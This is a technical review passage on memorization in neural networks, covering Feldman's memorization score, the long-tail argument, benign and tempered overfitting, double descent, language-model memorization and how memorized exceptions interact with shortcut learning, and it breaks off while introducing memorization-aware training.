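The random-label experiment showed that networks can memorize a whole dataset, but not that they do so when the labels are real. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) compared the two cases by training 100 copies of a small network, each from a different random start, for a single pass through the data. With real data, nearly all the copies got certain examples right and certain others wrong. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Examples would all be about equally hard for a method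 that stored them one by one, so the networks trained on real data must have been using patterns that the easy examples share.

They then gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest. The networks had learned the general patterns before they learned the wrong labels.

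The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives a reason for this order. Suppose that 25 of 500 cow photographs are labelled "camel". Early in training, the 475 correct labels push the network towards answering "cow" for cow-shaped animals and the 25 wrong ones push it the other way, so the net push is that of 450 correct labels. Once the network classifies the 475 correctly and with confidence, they stop pushing it, and it then fits the 25 one at a time.

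Model size has a similar effect to training time. According to *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), a network too small to fit the whole training set fits mostly the correctly labelled images and almost none of the mislabelled ones.

But a network also learns unusual examples late when their labels are correct. The 2024 survey puts atypical and mislabelled examples together here, since both pull against the majority. An example that the network fits late may be a mistake, or it may be the only photograph of a rare breed. (Stopping training early, a common defence against wrong labels, can therefore cost a model some of its rare correct examples.)

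### The memorization score

To study memorization one example at a time, researchers needed a number for it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplied one. For a training method A, a training set S and its i-th example, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ,

mem(A, S, i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S without example i]

To compute the score for one photograph, researchers train many models on the full set and many on the set without that photograph, each from a different random start. The score is how often the first group gives the photograph its listed label, minus how often the second group does. It is close to 1 if the models give the listed label only when they have trained on that photograph, and close to 0 if the rest of the data is enough for them to give that label.

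Here are three cow photographs with invented but plausible numbers. One shows an ordinary cow mislabelled "camel". Another shows the only Highland cow in the set, which is correctly labelled but looks more like a camel than like the other cows because of its long brown coat.

| Photograph | Model gives the listed label when trained with it | Model gives the listed label when trained without it | Score |
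| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cow labelled "camel" | 100% | 2% | 0.98 |
| Highland cow labelled "cow" | 100% | 5% | 0.95 |
| Ordinary cow labelled "cow" | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

The mislabelled cow and the Highland cow have nearly the same score, because in both cases the model would predict the other label from the rest of the data. Fitting the mislabelled cow is an error, since the model then gives the wrong answer for that photograph and perhaps for other cows that resemble it. Fitting the Highland cow gives the right answer and may help the model recognize other Highland cows. A high score therefore means that the model has memorized an example, whether or not doing so helps.

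Feldman also connects the score to the generalization gap. Averaged over all the training examples, the probability on the left of the minus sign is the training accuracy. The one on the right corresponds to held-out accuracy. So the average score equals the generalization gap, if one averages over the random choice of training set as well. The rules from the table of cows and camels show how this works:

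- The lookup table scores 0.5 on every photograph, since it would guess right half the time without having stored it. Its gap was 50 points.
- The shape rule with fifty exceptions scores 1 on the fifty mislabelled photographs and 0 on the other 950. The average is 0.05, and its gap was 5 points.
- The background rule scores 0 on every photograph, because taking out one cow on grass leaves the rule as it was.

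The background rule is therefore a shortcut that requires no memorization, while the shape rule uses no shortcut but requires memorizing fifty photographs as exceptions.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman's main claim is that a model often has to memorize to be as accurate as possible. Feldman observes that a class such as "cow" is a mixture of many kinds of picture. A few kinds are common, such as a black-and-white cow seen from the side, but many more are rare, and the rare ones together make up a substantial part of the data, known as the long tail. Feldman assumes that a model can't reliably label a rare kind until it has seen at least one example.

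In a training set of n photographs, many kinds of photograph will appear exactly once. Suppose one of these kinds makes up about 1/n of all photographs. Memorizing its single example then helps with every later photograph of that kind, which lowers the error by about 1/n. If the kind is far rarer, it will probably never appear again, and memorizing its example gains almost nothing. A single example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so a model can only get the benefit of memorizing the useful examples by memorizing the useless ones too.

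In the simplest version of the model, every photograph of a kind is identical and all labels are correct. Feldman proves that

extra error ≥ τ₁ × (number of once-seen training examples that the model gets wrong)

where "extra" is relative to the best possible learning method, and

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and E averages over the frequencies that kinds can have. The probability that a kind with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the kinds that appear once.

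Feldman works out a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are then the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A model that got all 8,500 wrong would have an extra error of 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 points. A model that guessed among ten classes would get a tenth of them right, so its extra error would be about 7 points, which is still large compared with the best possible error of about 15%.

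Label errors reduce the expected gain from memorizing a once-seen example, but fitting its label is still the best choice if that label is more likely to be right than any other. A model that does this will memorize some wrong labels. The ordinary cow labelled "camel" is a different case, because its label conflicts with those of hundreds of other cows. Feldman agrees with the traditional view that memorizing such a label is unnecessary and may do harm.

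Arpit and colleagues reported a result that seems to go against this. With dropout, a form of regularization that switches off random parts of a network during training, their networks fitted random labels much less well but did just as well on real data. They took this as a sign that generalization doesn't depend on memorization. Feldman replies that nearly all of the regularized networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%. By the equation between average score and gap, they were still memorizing a good deal. Only two of the regularization techniques kept training accuracy slightly below perfect, at around 97%, and with those two, networks that fitted random labels less well also had lower test accuracy.

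### Testing the argument on real images

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested whether memorized examples are useful in practice. Computing the memorization score directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. They instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), each on a random 70% of the images. Each image was in the training set for about 2,800 networks and absent for about 1,200, which is enough to estimate every image's score from the same networks. For ImageNet they used 2,000 networks.

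About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed these images and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points. Removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorized images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though some were mislabelled or showed nothing recognizable. But the difference is small, and removing an image isn't quite the same as training on it without memorizing it.

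Their other test is more convincing. It measures a training image's influence on a particular test image, defined as how often models label the test image correctly when the training image is included, minus how often they do when it isn't. If the long-tail argument is right, there should be many pairs in which a memorized training image has a large influence on one similar test image and little effect elsewhere. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended on a single training image.

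| Test images in CIFAR-100 | Accuracy with full training set | Accuracy without the influential training images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The drop on those 888 images accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. So the influential training images, at most 1,015 of the 50,000, helped almost only with their counterparts in the test set, as the long-tail argument predicts.

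Part of the effect comes from how the datasets were assembled. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and memorizing one copy helps with the other. That benefit wouldn't carry over to photographs from elsewhere. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar things without coming from the same series. Simpler datasets had fewer such pairs. MNIST, with its thousands of similar examples of each digit, had only 35.

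Evidence from other areas also supports the long-tail theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and a later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts it as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples also help a model with new combinations of them. Feldman cites results on differential privacy, a family of training methods that prevent memorization by strictly limiting the effect of any one example. One such method reached 82.7% accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same model without the limit. On MNIST, the figures were 98% and 99.2%. These methods also add random noise, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

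If the argument is right, preventing memorization reduces accuracy mostly for groups with few examples in the training data. Feldman and Zhang draw this conclusion for both differential privacy and model compression.

According to the 2025 survey, it is unclear whether the proofs apply to more typical datasets, and memorization may well lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. The proofs also depend heavily on the assumption that a model can't label a rare kind without having seen it. If a network could work out from other long-haired animals that a Highland cow is a cow, it wouldn't need to memorize the photograph.

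### What it costs to fit wrong labels

In the earlier example with 5% wrong labels, storing fifty exceptions cost the shape rule nothing on new photographs, while copying the closest match cost 5 points. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, turn this difference into a classification, based on what happens to the error on new data as the training set grows without limit:

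| Type of overfitting | Error on new data, with ever more training examples | How one might draw a curve through noisy points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | Approaches the lowest possible error | A smooth curve with a very thin spike at each point |
| Tempered | Levels off above the lowest possible error | Straight lines from each point to the next |
| Catastrophic | Gets as bad as guessing (or grows without limit, if the task is to predict a number) | One polynomial through all the points, which swings wildly between them |

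Copying the closest match is tempered. However many photographs the rule has to choose from, one in twenty still carries the wrong label.

Several theorists had proved that overfitting can be benign. To test whether this holds in real networks, Mallinar and colleagues trained image networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 until they fitted every label, varying the share of flipped labels and the amount of data. The networks' error on correctly labelled test images did not fall to zero as the data grew. In the classification experiments, it became roughly linear in the share of wrong labels, rising by about one percentage point for each additional point. In this respect, the networks were much like the copying rule. The same thing happened even when the true label was the same for every input and only a small share of training labels was wrong.

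The networks were close to benign earlier in training, before they had fitted the wrong labels. So the order of learning that Arpit and colleagues described also determines the harm, which appears only once the network starts to fit the wrong labels.

The number of dimensions in the data explains part of the disagreement with the earlier proofs. Mallinar and colleagues analysed kernel regression, a simpler method that very wide networks resemble under certain conditions. If the noise in the labels has variance σ² and the data have d dimensions, then for the kernel that corresponds to a common type of network the squared error approaches

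σ² × (d + 1)/d

The lowest possible error is σ², and fitting the noise adds σ²/d to it. This addition is 10% of the noise variance in 10 dimensions and 0.1% in 1,000. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, which the researchers checked in simulations. Many proofs of benign overfitting assume that the number of dimensions is at least as large as the number of examples, or grows with it. Mallinar and colleagues keep the number of dimensions fixed while the data grow, which is closer to what happens when a developer collects more photographs.

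Later proofs for neural networks are consistent with this. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) shows that overfitting shifts gradually from tempered to benign as the number of dimensions increases, and *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that overfitting is tempered in networks whose weights can each take only two values. When a dataset has few wrong labels, tempered overfitting adds little test error, which is why networks that fit their training data perfectly can do so well on standard benchmarks even if their overfitting isn't strictly benign.

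### Double descent

Fitting noise raises test error most when a model is only just large enough to fit every training label, a size called the interpolation threshold. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks of increasing size on the same data. Test error fell as the networks grew, rose to a peak at the interpolation threshold, and then fell a second time, hence the name.

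A linear model shows why this size is the worst. With as many weights as training examples, generally only one setting of the weights fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, even if it makes the predictions between the training examples worse. With more weights than examples, infinitely many settings fit. Zhang and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent, started from zero, then finds the setting with the smallest weights, as measured by their norm. That setting tends to disturb the other predictions less. But small weights can't be the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed MNIST images before fitting such a model, the norm of its weights rose from about 220 to 390, yet test error halved.

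Wrong labels make the peak much higher. The same group's 2019 blog post on Windows on Theory, *Deep Double Descent*, describes the peak without added label noise as "much smaller and easy to miss". *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) found no peak on MNIST with correct labels, while on CIFAR-10 the peak grew as the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 10% and 20%. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* reports the effect on the standard version of CIFAR-100, with no added errors, so noise isn't strictly necessary.

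Double descent can make additional data harmful. Fitting more examples takes a larger model, so adding data raises the threshold, and a model that was comfortably above it may end up at the peak in test error. Nakkiran and colleagues also found a double descent over training time, in which a single network's test error falls, rises and falls again as training continues.

So a model that memorizes wrong labels loses little test accuracy when it is far larger than the threshold, few labels are wrong, and the data have many dimensions. It loses a lot near the threshold. In many ordinary cases in between, the loss is moderate and roughly proportional to the noise.

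### What language models store, and when

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in very large collections of text, and they can reproduce some of this text word for word. In research on language models, "memorization" often refers to this ability rather than to Feldman's score.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to measure how much such models store. Lu and colleagues (2024) found that the number of facts a model can hold grows roughly in proportion to its size. The number also rises with more passes through the data, but each pass adds less than the one before. Carlini and colleagues (2022) found that larger models reproduce more of their training text. Models also reproduce more text when it is repeated in the training data, and removing duplicates reduces this effect.

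*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines when memorization happens in Pythia, a family of models whose developers released the training data and many intermediate versions. A passage counts as memorized if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. The study followed 32 memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, 32 that occurred at most five times, and two comparison groups of equally common passages that were not memorized.

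In a model with a billion parameters, the memorized passages became easier to predict than the comparison passages within the first 1% of training, after 256 steps for frequent passages and about 1,000 for rare ones. By step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80% of the memorized tokens correctly, almost twice the share in the comparison groups. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at around the same time.

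Arpit and colleagues saw a different order in image networks, which learned general patterns before memorizing. The two results needn't conflict, because a wrong label contradicts what the network learns from other images, while a memorized passage of ordinary English mostly agrees with the rest of the text. There is therefore less reason to expect the model to learn the passage late. Eichin and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to noisy labels.

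They also looked at why some passages need repetition. They split each change in the model's weights by the text that caused it, and checked whether each part made a passage easier or harder to predict. Training on other text tended to undo what the model had learned about the frequent passages, so the model needed many repetitions of them. Other text had little effect on the rare passages, on average, and a few occurrences were enough.

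The study is small, at 128 passages per model, and covers models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Its definition of memorization also caused a problem, because in Eichin and colleagues' tests the models failed to reproduce word for word between 10% and 20% of the passages on an existing list of memorized text. Small numerical differences between computers were probably the cause.

### Where memorization ends and generalization begins

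A text can count as memorized under one definition and not under another. Suppose a poem appears 100 times in the training data and the model can recite it. The model has memorized the poem by the word-for-word test. But removing one copy would change almost nothing, so each copy has a Feldman score of about zero. Gan and colleagues describe another criterion, from Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), under which a model has memorized a text if a much shorter prompt can get the model to produce it.

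*SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorization in language models, loosely describes memorization as learning with little generalization, with "no clear demarcation" between the two. A model that correctly names a person's university may not have memorized that fact. It may have read that the person studies under a certain professor and that the professor works at that university, and inferred the answer. A model that fails to recite a text may still have it stored in its weights, and a better prompt might bring it out.

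Eichin and colleagues offer some evidence that memorization and generalization can be separated, at least for word-for-word recall. They set a tiny fraction of a model's weights to zero, chosen for their role in learning the memorized passages. The model could no longer reproduce those passages, but its predictions on the comparison passages became only slightly worse. The researchers did not establish what else the change affected, and other researchers they cite have found the two to be entangled.

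The Highland cow raises the same difficulty for Feldman's score, because a model that memorizes the photograph and then recognizes a second Highland cow has generalized from one example. Feldman and Zhang can describe this without contradiction because they measure an example's effect on itself separately from its effect on other examples, and both can be large. The score also depends on the rest of the training set. With twenty more Highland cows, the original photograph's score would drop to almost zero, even if the model still recognized the cow by the same long coat.

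## The view that memorization is what makes shortcuts harmful

Memorizing the only Highland cow in its training set may help a network recognize the next one. Memorizing a cow on sand is less useful, because learning the shape of a cow would have let the network recognize every cow on sand. Bayat and colleagues argue that memorization is harmful in this second case, because once a network has memorized the photographs that its shortcut gets wrong, it has no training errors left that could lead it to learn the core feature. On this view, a shortcut does lasting damage mainly in combination with memorization, so it makes little sense to treat shortcut learning and memorization as separate failures.

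### A fourth rule for cows and camels

Besides the lookup table, the background rule and the shape rule, a large model has a fourth option, which is to go by background and store the 100 exceptions (100% in training, about 90% on i.i.d. held-out data and about 10% with the backgrounds swapped). Splitting the photographs by background shows how this differs from the plain background rule:

| Rule | Training, usual background | Training, exceptions | New, usual background | New, exceptions |
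| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Background | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Background with stored exceptions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The stored details don't recur in new photographs, so the two background rules give the same answer to every one. Memorizing the exceptions therefore hasn't made any new prediction worse. If memorization did harm, it did so during training, by keeping the model from learning shape.

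Once a network has learned the background rule, it learns mainly from the 100 exceptions. It can fit them by learning shape or by learning the noise patterns of 100 photographs. Either way the training loss ends up close to zero, and after that the weights hardly change. Bayat and colleagues compare the stored noise patterns to Ptolemy's epicycles. These orbits within orbits let astronomers explain why a few planets sometimes appeared to move backwards and still keep the Earth at the centre of the universe.

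### A simulation in which memorization can be switched off

To test the argument, Bayat and colleagues built a task with three kinds of input. A core number indicates the label, and a shortcut number agrees with it in 90% of training examples but in only half of test examples. The remaining inputs are random noise, different for every example. The shortcut number is on a larger scale, so the model learns it first.

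Without the noise, the model first relied on the shortcut and soon got the majority right. Only the core number could then help it fit the exceptions, so it shifted its weight there and learned to classify new exceptions correctly too. With the noise, the model also started with the shortcut, but it used the noise patterns to fit the exceptions. It never shifted to the core number, and it failed on new exceptions.

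They also prove a version of this for linear classifiers. The number of training examples n grows without limit, while a penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, though more slowly than 1/√n. Training accuracy tends to 100% in both cases, but the answers on new examples differ:

- Without example-specific noise, the classifier's answer tends to match the label.
- With it, the answer tends to match the shortcut.

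If the shortcut agrees with the label in half of the test examples, noise therefore lowers test accuracy from 100% to 50%. The second result requires enough noise dimensions (many more than log n) that the patterns of different examples barely overlap. It also requires the shortcut's scale to be large enough that training picks it up first. The theorem covers any shortcut that agrees with the label in more than 50.1% of training examples. This claim is much stronger than the simulation supports, since a model relying on such a weak shortcut would have to memorize almost half of its training set.

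One of the two important cases the theorem leaves out is a noisy core feature. If the core number sometimes indicates the wrong label, no classifier that relies on it alone can reach 100% accuracy on new examples, so the result for noise-free inputs can only hold when the core feature is close to perfect. In Li's two-feature model, where the core feature is noisy and the classifier has no means of memorizing examples, it adopts the shortcut simply because the shortcut predicts the label better.

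The other case is a core feature that is perfect but hard to compute. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network saw fresh examples at every step and so could not memorize any, yet it learned the shortcut when exceptions were rare enough. Memorization is therefore not necessary for a harmful shortcut. (Their simulations with more exceptions fit Bayat and colleagues' account better, because there the network did eventually learn the core feature.)

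Example-specific noise is not always harmful either. In another simulation, Bayat and colleagues fitted a curve to points with noisy labels. With a little example-specific noise in the inputs, the model learned the true curve and used the noise only to fit the label errors. With ten times as much, it relied on the noise so heavily that it only partly learned the curve. Without input noise, it had to bend the curve through every wrong label, and its predictions between the points were the worst of the three.

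### Larger models and reweighted data

Researchers can't remove the example-specific details from real images, but they can vary how much a model can store. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds, reweighting the loss so that the four groups in each dataset counted equally. Blond men, for example, make up less than 1% of the CelebA training images but received a quarter of the weight in the loss. A model too small to store these images then has to find a rule that works for them.

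The CelebA experiments varied the width of an image network from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds experiments put each image through a fixed, pretrained network and trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random features of the output.

| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks that fit every example | 0% | over 60% |
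| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit every example | 0% | 42.4% or more |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model. But the small models used a better rule. The larger models could have used the same rule and memorized the examples it got wrong, but they didn't.

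Sagawa and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulation with 3,000 examples, 10% of them exceptions. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, or made the four groups equally large, a large model had the lowest worst-group error instead.

Their explanation is that large models tend towards the solution that requires storing the fewest examples. We can make a rough count from the simulation's settings. Each input has 100 core numbers, which average +1 or −1 depending on the label but are so noisy that even the best core rule gets about 16% of examples wrong. A model using that rule would have to store about 476 of the 3,000 examples. The shortcut numbers are much less noisy, so a model that relies on them has to store only the 300 exceptions. If the groups were equal in size,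 the shortcut would fail on 1,500 examples, and the core rule would require storing fewer.

They also prove this for a linear model. With enough noise features, worst-group error is at least two thirds, while the same model without noise features can stay below a quarter. The proof covers an extreme case, in which at most one example in 2,001 is an exception.

Reweighting stops working in large models. Once a linear model can fit every example, long training leads to the solution with the smallest weights that fits them all, and that solution depends on which examples are in the training set, not on how much each one counts. So Sagawa and colleagues discarded majority examples until all four groups were the same size. This left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds, but larger models now had better worst-group accuracy than smaller ones. On CelebA, a large network trained this way had a worst-group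 error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the images with reweighting. Average error was about 11% for both.

A balanced sample would help under any explanation of shortcuts, because the background or gender no longer predicts the label in it. The contrast with reweighting is stronger evidence that memorization plays a role, because reweighting also balances the groups but fails once the model is large enough to memorize the exceptions.

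But the same experiments count against the broader claim that memorization is what makes shortcuts harmful. Sagawa and colleagues found that models trained without reweighting had poor worst-group accuracy at every size. A small model that can't memorize the exceptions may get them wrong, as a rule that uses only the background does. In these experiments, memorization cancelled the benefit of reweighting, but the models relied on the shortcut whether or not they memorized the exceptions.

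### Why a few exceptions are cheap to fit

When the core feature predicts the label perfectly, as the bird does in Waterbirds, a rule based on that feature alone has no exceptions to memorize. The number of memorized examples therefore explains less about why a model might still prefer the background, and one has to look at the size of the weights.

The margin of an example is a linear classifier's score in the correct direction, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The small-weight solution that long training approaches is known as the maximum-margin solution. It has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. (The size, or norm, of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares.)

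Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, start by reducing the cows and camels to four points, one for each combination of animal and background, with the animal always indicating the label. The maximum-margin classifier then gives the background no weight, however strongly it correlates with the label. (Training that stops after a finite time still gives the background some weight, even though there is nothing to memorize.) The four points seem to contain everything that matters about the problem, which makes it puzzling that real classifiers rely on the background.

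Their answer is that real cows differ from one another. When they fitted maximum-margin classifiers to MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images, the norm of the weights grew with the number of training examples. They don't prove that this must happen, but suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples. If it does happen, a classifier has two ways to fit the cows and camels:

- It can use shape for all 1,000 photographs, which takes large weights.
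- It can put some weight on the background, which handles the 900 ordinary photographs, and fit only the 100 exceptions by shape. This takes much smaller weights.

Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference a geometric skew. Let r be the norm needed to fit the exceptions by the core feature, divided by the norm needed to fit everyone that way. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w_S in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

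1 − 2√r ≤ w_S ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is 0.04, the weight on the shortcut is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so a training example with a margin of 1 would be misclassified. When r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, and reversing the shortcut makes little difference. As exceptions become rarer, r shrinks and reliance on the shortcut grows. The theorem is about linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues saw a similar failure in an image network. They added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images, with the line's colour correlated with the class only in training. Accuracy on shifted data fell by at least 10 points.

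In this account, the classifier stores the exceptions by using shape rather than just a list of noise patterns, but the version of shape it learns has only had to work for 100 animals.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* analyses the case where the classifier does use noise. Each input has a perfect core number (+1 or −1), a shortcut number ten times as large, and several hundred noise values. For a rough calculation of how attractive the shortcut is, suppose there are 1,000 noise values and ten exceptions.

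- To give every example a margin of 1 through the core number, the classifier needs a weight of 1, and the square of that is 1.
- To do so through the shortcut for the majority, it needs a weight of only 0.1, because the shortcut number is ten times as large. The square is 0.01.
- The shortcut gives each exception a margin of −1, so its noise pattern has to add 2. A typical pattern has a squared length of 1,000, and adding 2 through it costs 4/1,000, or 0.004. Ten exceptions cost 0.04.

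The shortcut with ten stored exceptions therefore needs squared weights totaling 0.05, compared with 1 for the core rule. Chance overlaps between the noise patterns raise that figure, but it stays well below 1. Each further exception also adds to the total, so a classifier with hundreds of them would have smaller squared weights if it used the core number instead.

In the paper's own experiment, a linear model with 300 inputs fitted all 1,000 training examples, in which a shortcut was right 90% of the time. It scored below 40% on new data with the shortcut reversed, and only about 30% on new exceptions to the shortcut. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so it was not overparameterized in the usual sense. The result extends Sagawa and colleagues' argument to smaller models and to tasks with a perfect core feature.

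It also explains why Li's classifier made no mistakes when its core feature was perfect. Li's model has no noise values, so the classifier could fit the exceptions only through the core feature.

A classifier that relies on a perfect core feature gives every example the same margin, whereas one that relies on the shortcut gives the majority larger margins than the exceptions. The paper therefore proposes a loss that rises again when a margin gets too large. Four versions of this loss raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA, and from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was still well below average accuracy.

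### When fitting every example rules out a stable rule

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no training method can find a classifier that fits all its training data without relying on the shortcut. The proof isn't limited to maximum-margin classifiers, which are only one kind of classifier that fits all its training data.

They consider data from two sources, such as two hospitals. Each input is the sum of a core signal, a shortcut signal and very high-dimensional random noise. The core signal is equally strong at every hospital. The strength of the shortcut signal, θ, differs between hospitals and can be anywhere from −1 to 1. When θ is negative, the shortcut points to the wrong label. The aim is to train a linear classifier that works for every θ, and the training method is given the hospital each patient came from.

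The first of the proof's two steps shows that the only classifiers that matter are weighted sums of the training examples. In so many dimensions, the only information about the core and shortcut signals is in those examples, so anything else in the classifier has almost no effect on its predictions.

The second step concerns what such a sum must contain. The noise patterns of different patients barely overlap, so to give a patient a clear positive margin, the classifier has to include much of that patient's own pattern. But each patient's input also contains the signals, so adding the input adds them too. Suppose θ is 1 for 800 patients from one hospital and 0 for 100 patients from the other. An equally weighted sum then contains 900 copies of the core signal and 800 copies of the shortcut signal. The classifier could remove the shortcut only by giving the 800 patients little or no weight,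 and then it could no longer fit them.

If the shortcut contributes at least as much to the score as the core signal does at θ = 1, the two cancel out at some negative θ, and accuracy at a hospital with that θ is 50%. Wald and colleagues prove that if the shortcut signal is strong enough relative to the core signal, this happens with high probability for every method that fits all training examples with a margin above a chosen threshold. The threshold can be very small, and the two hospitals can have the same number of patients.

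In this setting, there is a classifier that fits all the data and ignores the shortcut, but the data don't contain enough information to pick it out from the others. The task becomes possible if the method doesn't have to fit every example. Wald and colleagues train one classifier per hospital on half of the data, then use the other half to learn how to combine the two. For example, if θ is 1 at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second, doubling the second classifier and subtracting the first removes the shortcut (2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0) and keeps the core signal (2 − 1 = 1). The second step learns only two numbers, which is too few to memorize the examples.

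They also trained classifiers on Waterbirds with a penalty meant to equalize one type of error between the two backgrounds. The penalty stopped working once the model had about 1,000 features, enough to fit all the training images. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference in this error by about 20% on average at any model size.

The margin requirement limits how far this result extends. Wald and colleagues point out that, with no limit on a model's capacity, adding special cases for the training points can make any classifier fit all of them. The shape rule with fifty exceptions, for example, is as stable as the plain shape rule. So fitting all the training data need not lead to reliance on a shortcut. The theorem shows that it does for linear classifiers in high dimensions, where a model can't keep its exceptions separate from its rule.

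### Looking for stored exceptions inside networks

If networks store exceptions, it should be possible to find where. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for the location in an image network trained on Waterbirds. They switched off up to three of its channels (a channel applies one small filter across the whole image), choosing those that most affected a given group's loss or had the largest weights. They then measured how much each group's training accuracy changed.

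When they chose channels by their effect on the loss, accuracy shifted by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups and at most 2.15 points in the majority groups. This might only mean that the network's predictions were less certain for minority images, so any disturbance would change more of those predictions. Test images from the same groups help check this, because the network's predictions were no more certain for them. When the researchers switched off the three channels with the largest weights, training accuracy on waterbirds on land changed by 10.7 points and test accuracy by 0.3. One would expect this gap if the channels held information about particular training images. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because 10.7 points is only six of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. For landbirds on water, the same intervention affected test accuracy slightly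 more than training accuracy.

The network's accuracy before any of these changes is a bigger problem for the view:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |

If memorization had left no learning signal in the exceptions, training accuracy on them should be close to 100%. But this network misclassified 52% of landbirds on water in training and 64% in testing, so memorization can have hidden at most 12 points of the test error. The network still relied on the background, even though it had many training errors left to learn from.

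You et al. probably studied a network that was not fully trained, because they kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. That version may date from before the network had fitted the exceptions. The networks that Sagawa et al. trained in 2019 fitted almost all of their exceptions, so the argument about a lost learning signal applies much better to them.

*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) reserves part of a network for memorized examples from the start of training, using a method called example-tied dropout. In the paper's network for CelebA, a fifth of the channels in one layer are active for every image. Each image also activates its own random selection of the remaining channels, which are meant to store whatever is particular to that image and are switched off after training. The trained network classified about 45% of the worst group correctly with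 these channels on and about 80% with them off.

This comes closer to a direct test than comparing separately trained models, since both figures come from the same weights. But it doesn't prove that the discarded channels held only memorized images. With these settings, each was active for about a fifth of the training set, or over 32,000 images, more than enough to learn a general association between gender and hair colour. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that their assumption about which channels memorize needs further study.

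The result is also in some tension with the claim that memorization removes any pressure on a network to learn the core feature. If the shared channels could identify hair colour for about 80% of the worst group, they had learned a good deal about it while the other channels were available for memorizing.

### Training methods built on the view

If memorization is the cause, preventing it should make a network less dependent on shortcuts. Bayat and colleagues' method, memorization-aware training, first splits the data randomly in half and trains a network on each half. Each network then predicts the labels of the other half. Because it wasn't trained on those images, it can't rely on memorized labels, and the images it gets wrong tend to be the exceptions to the shortcut.

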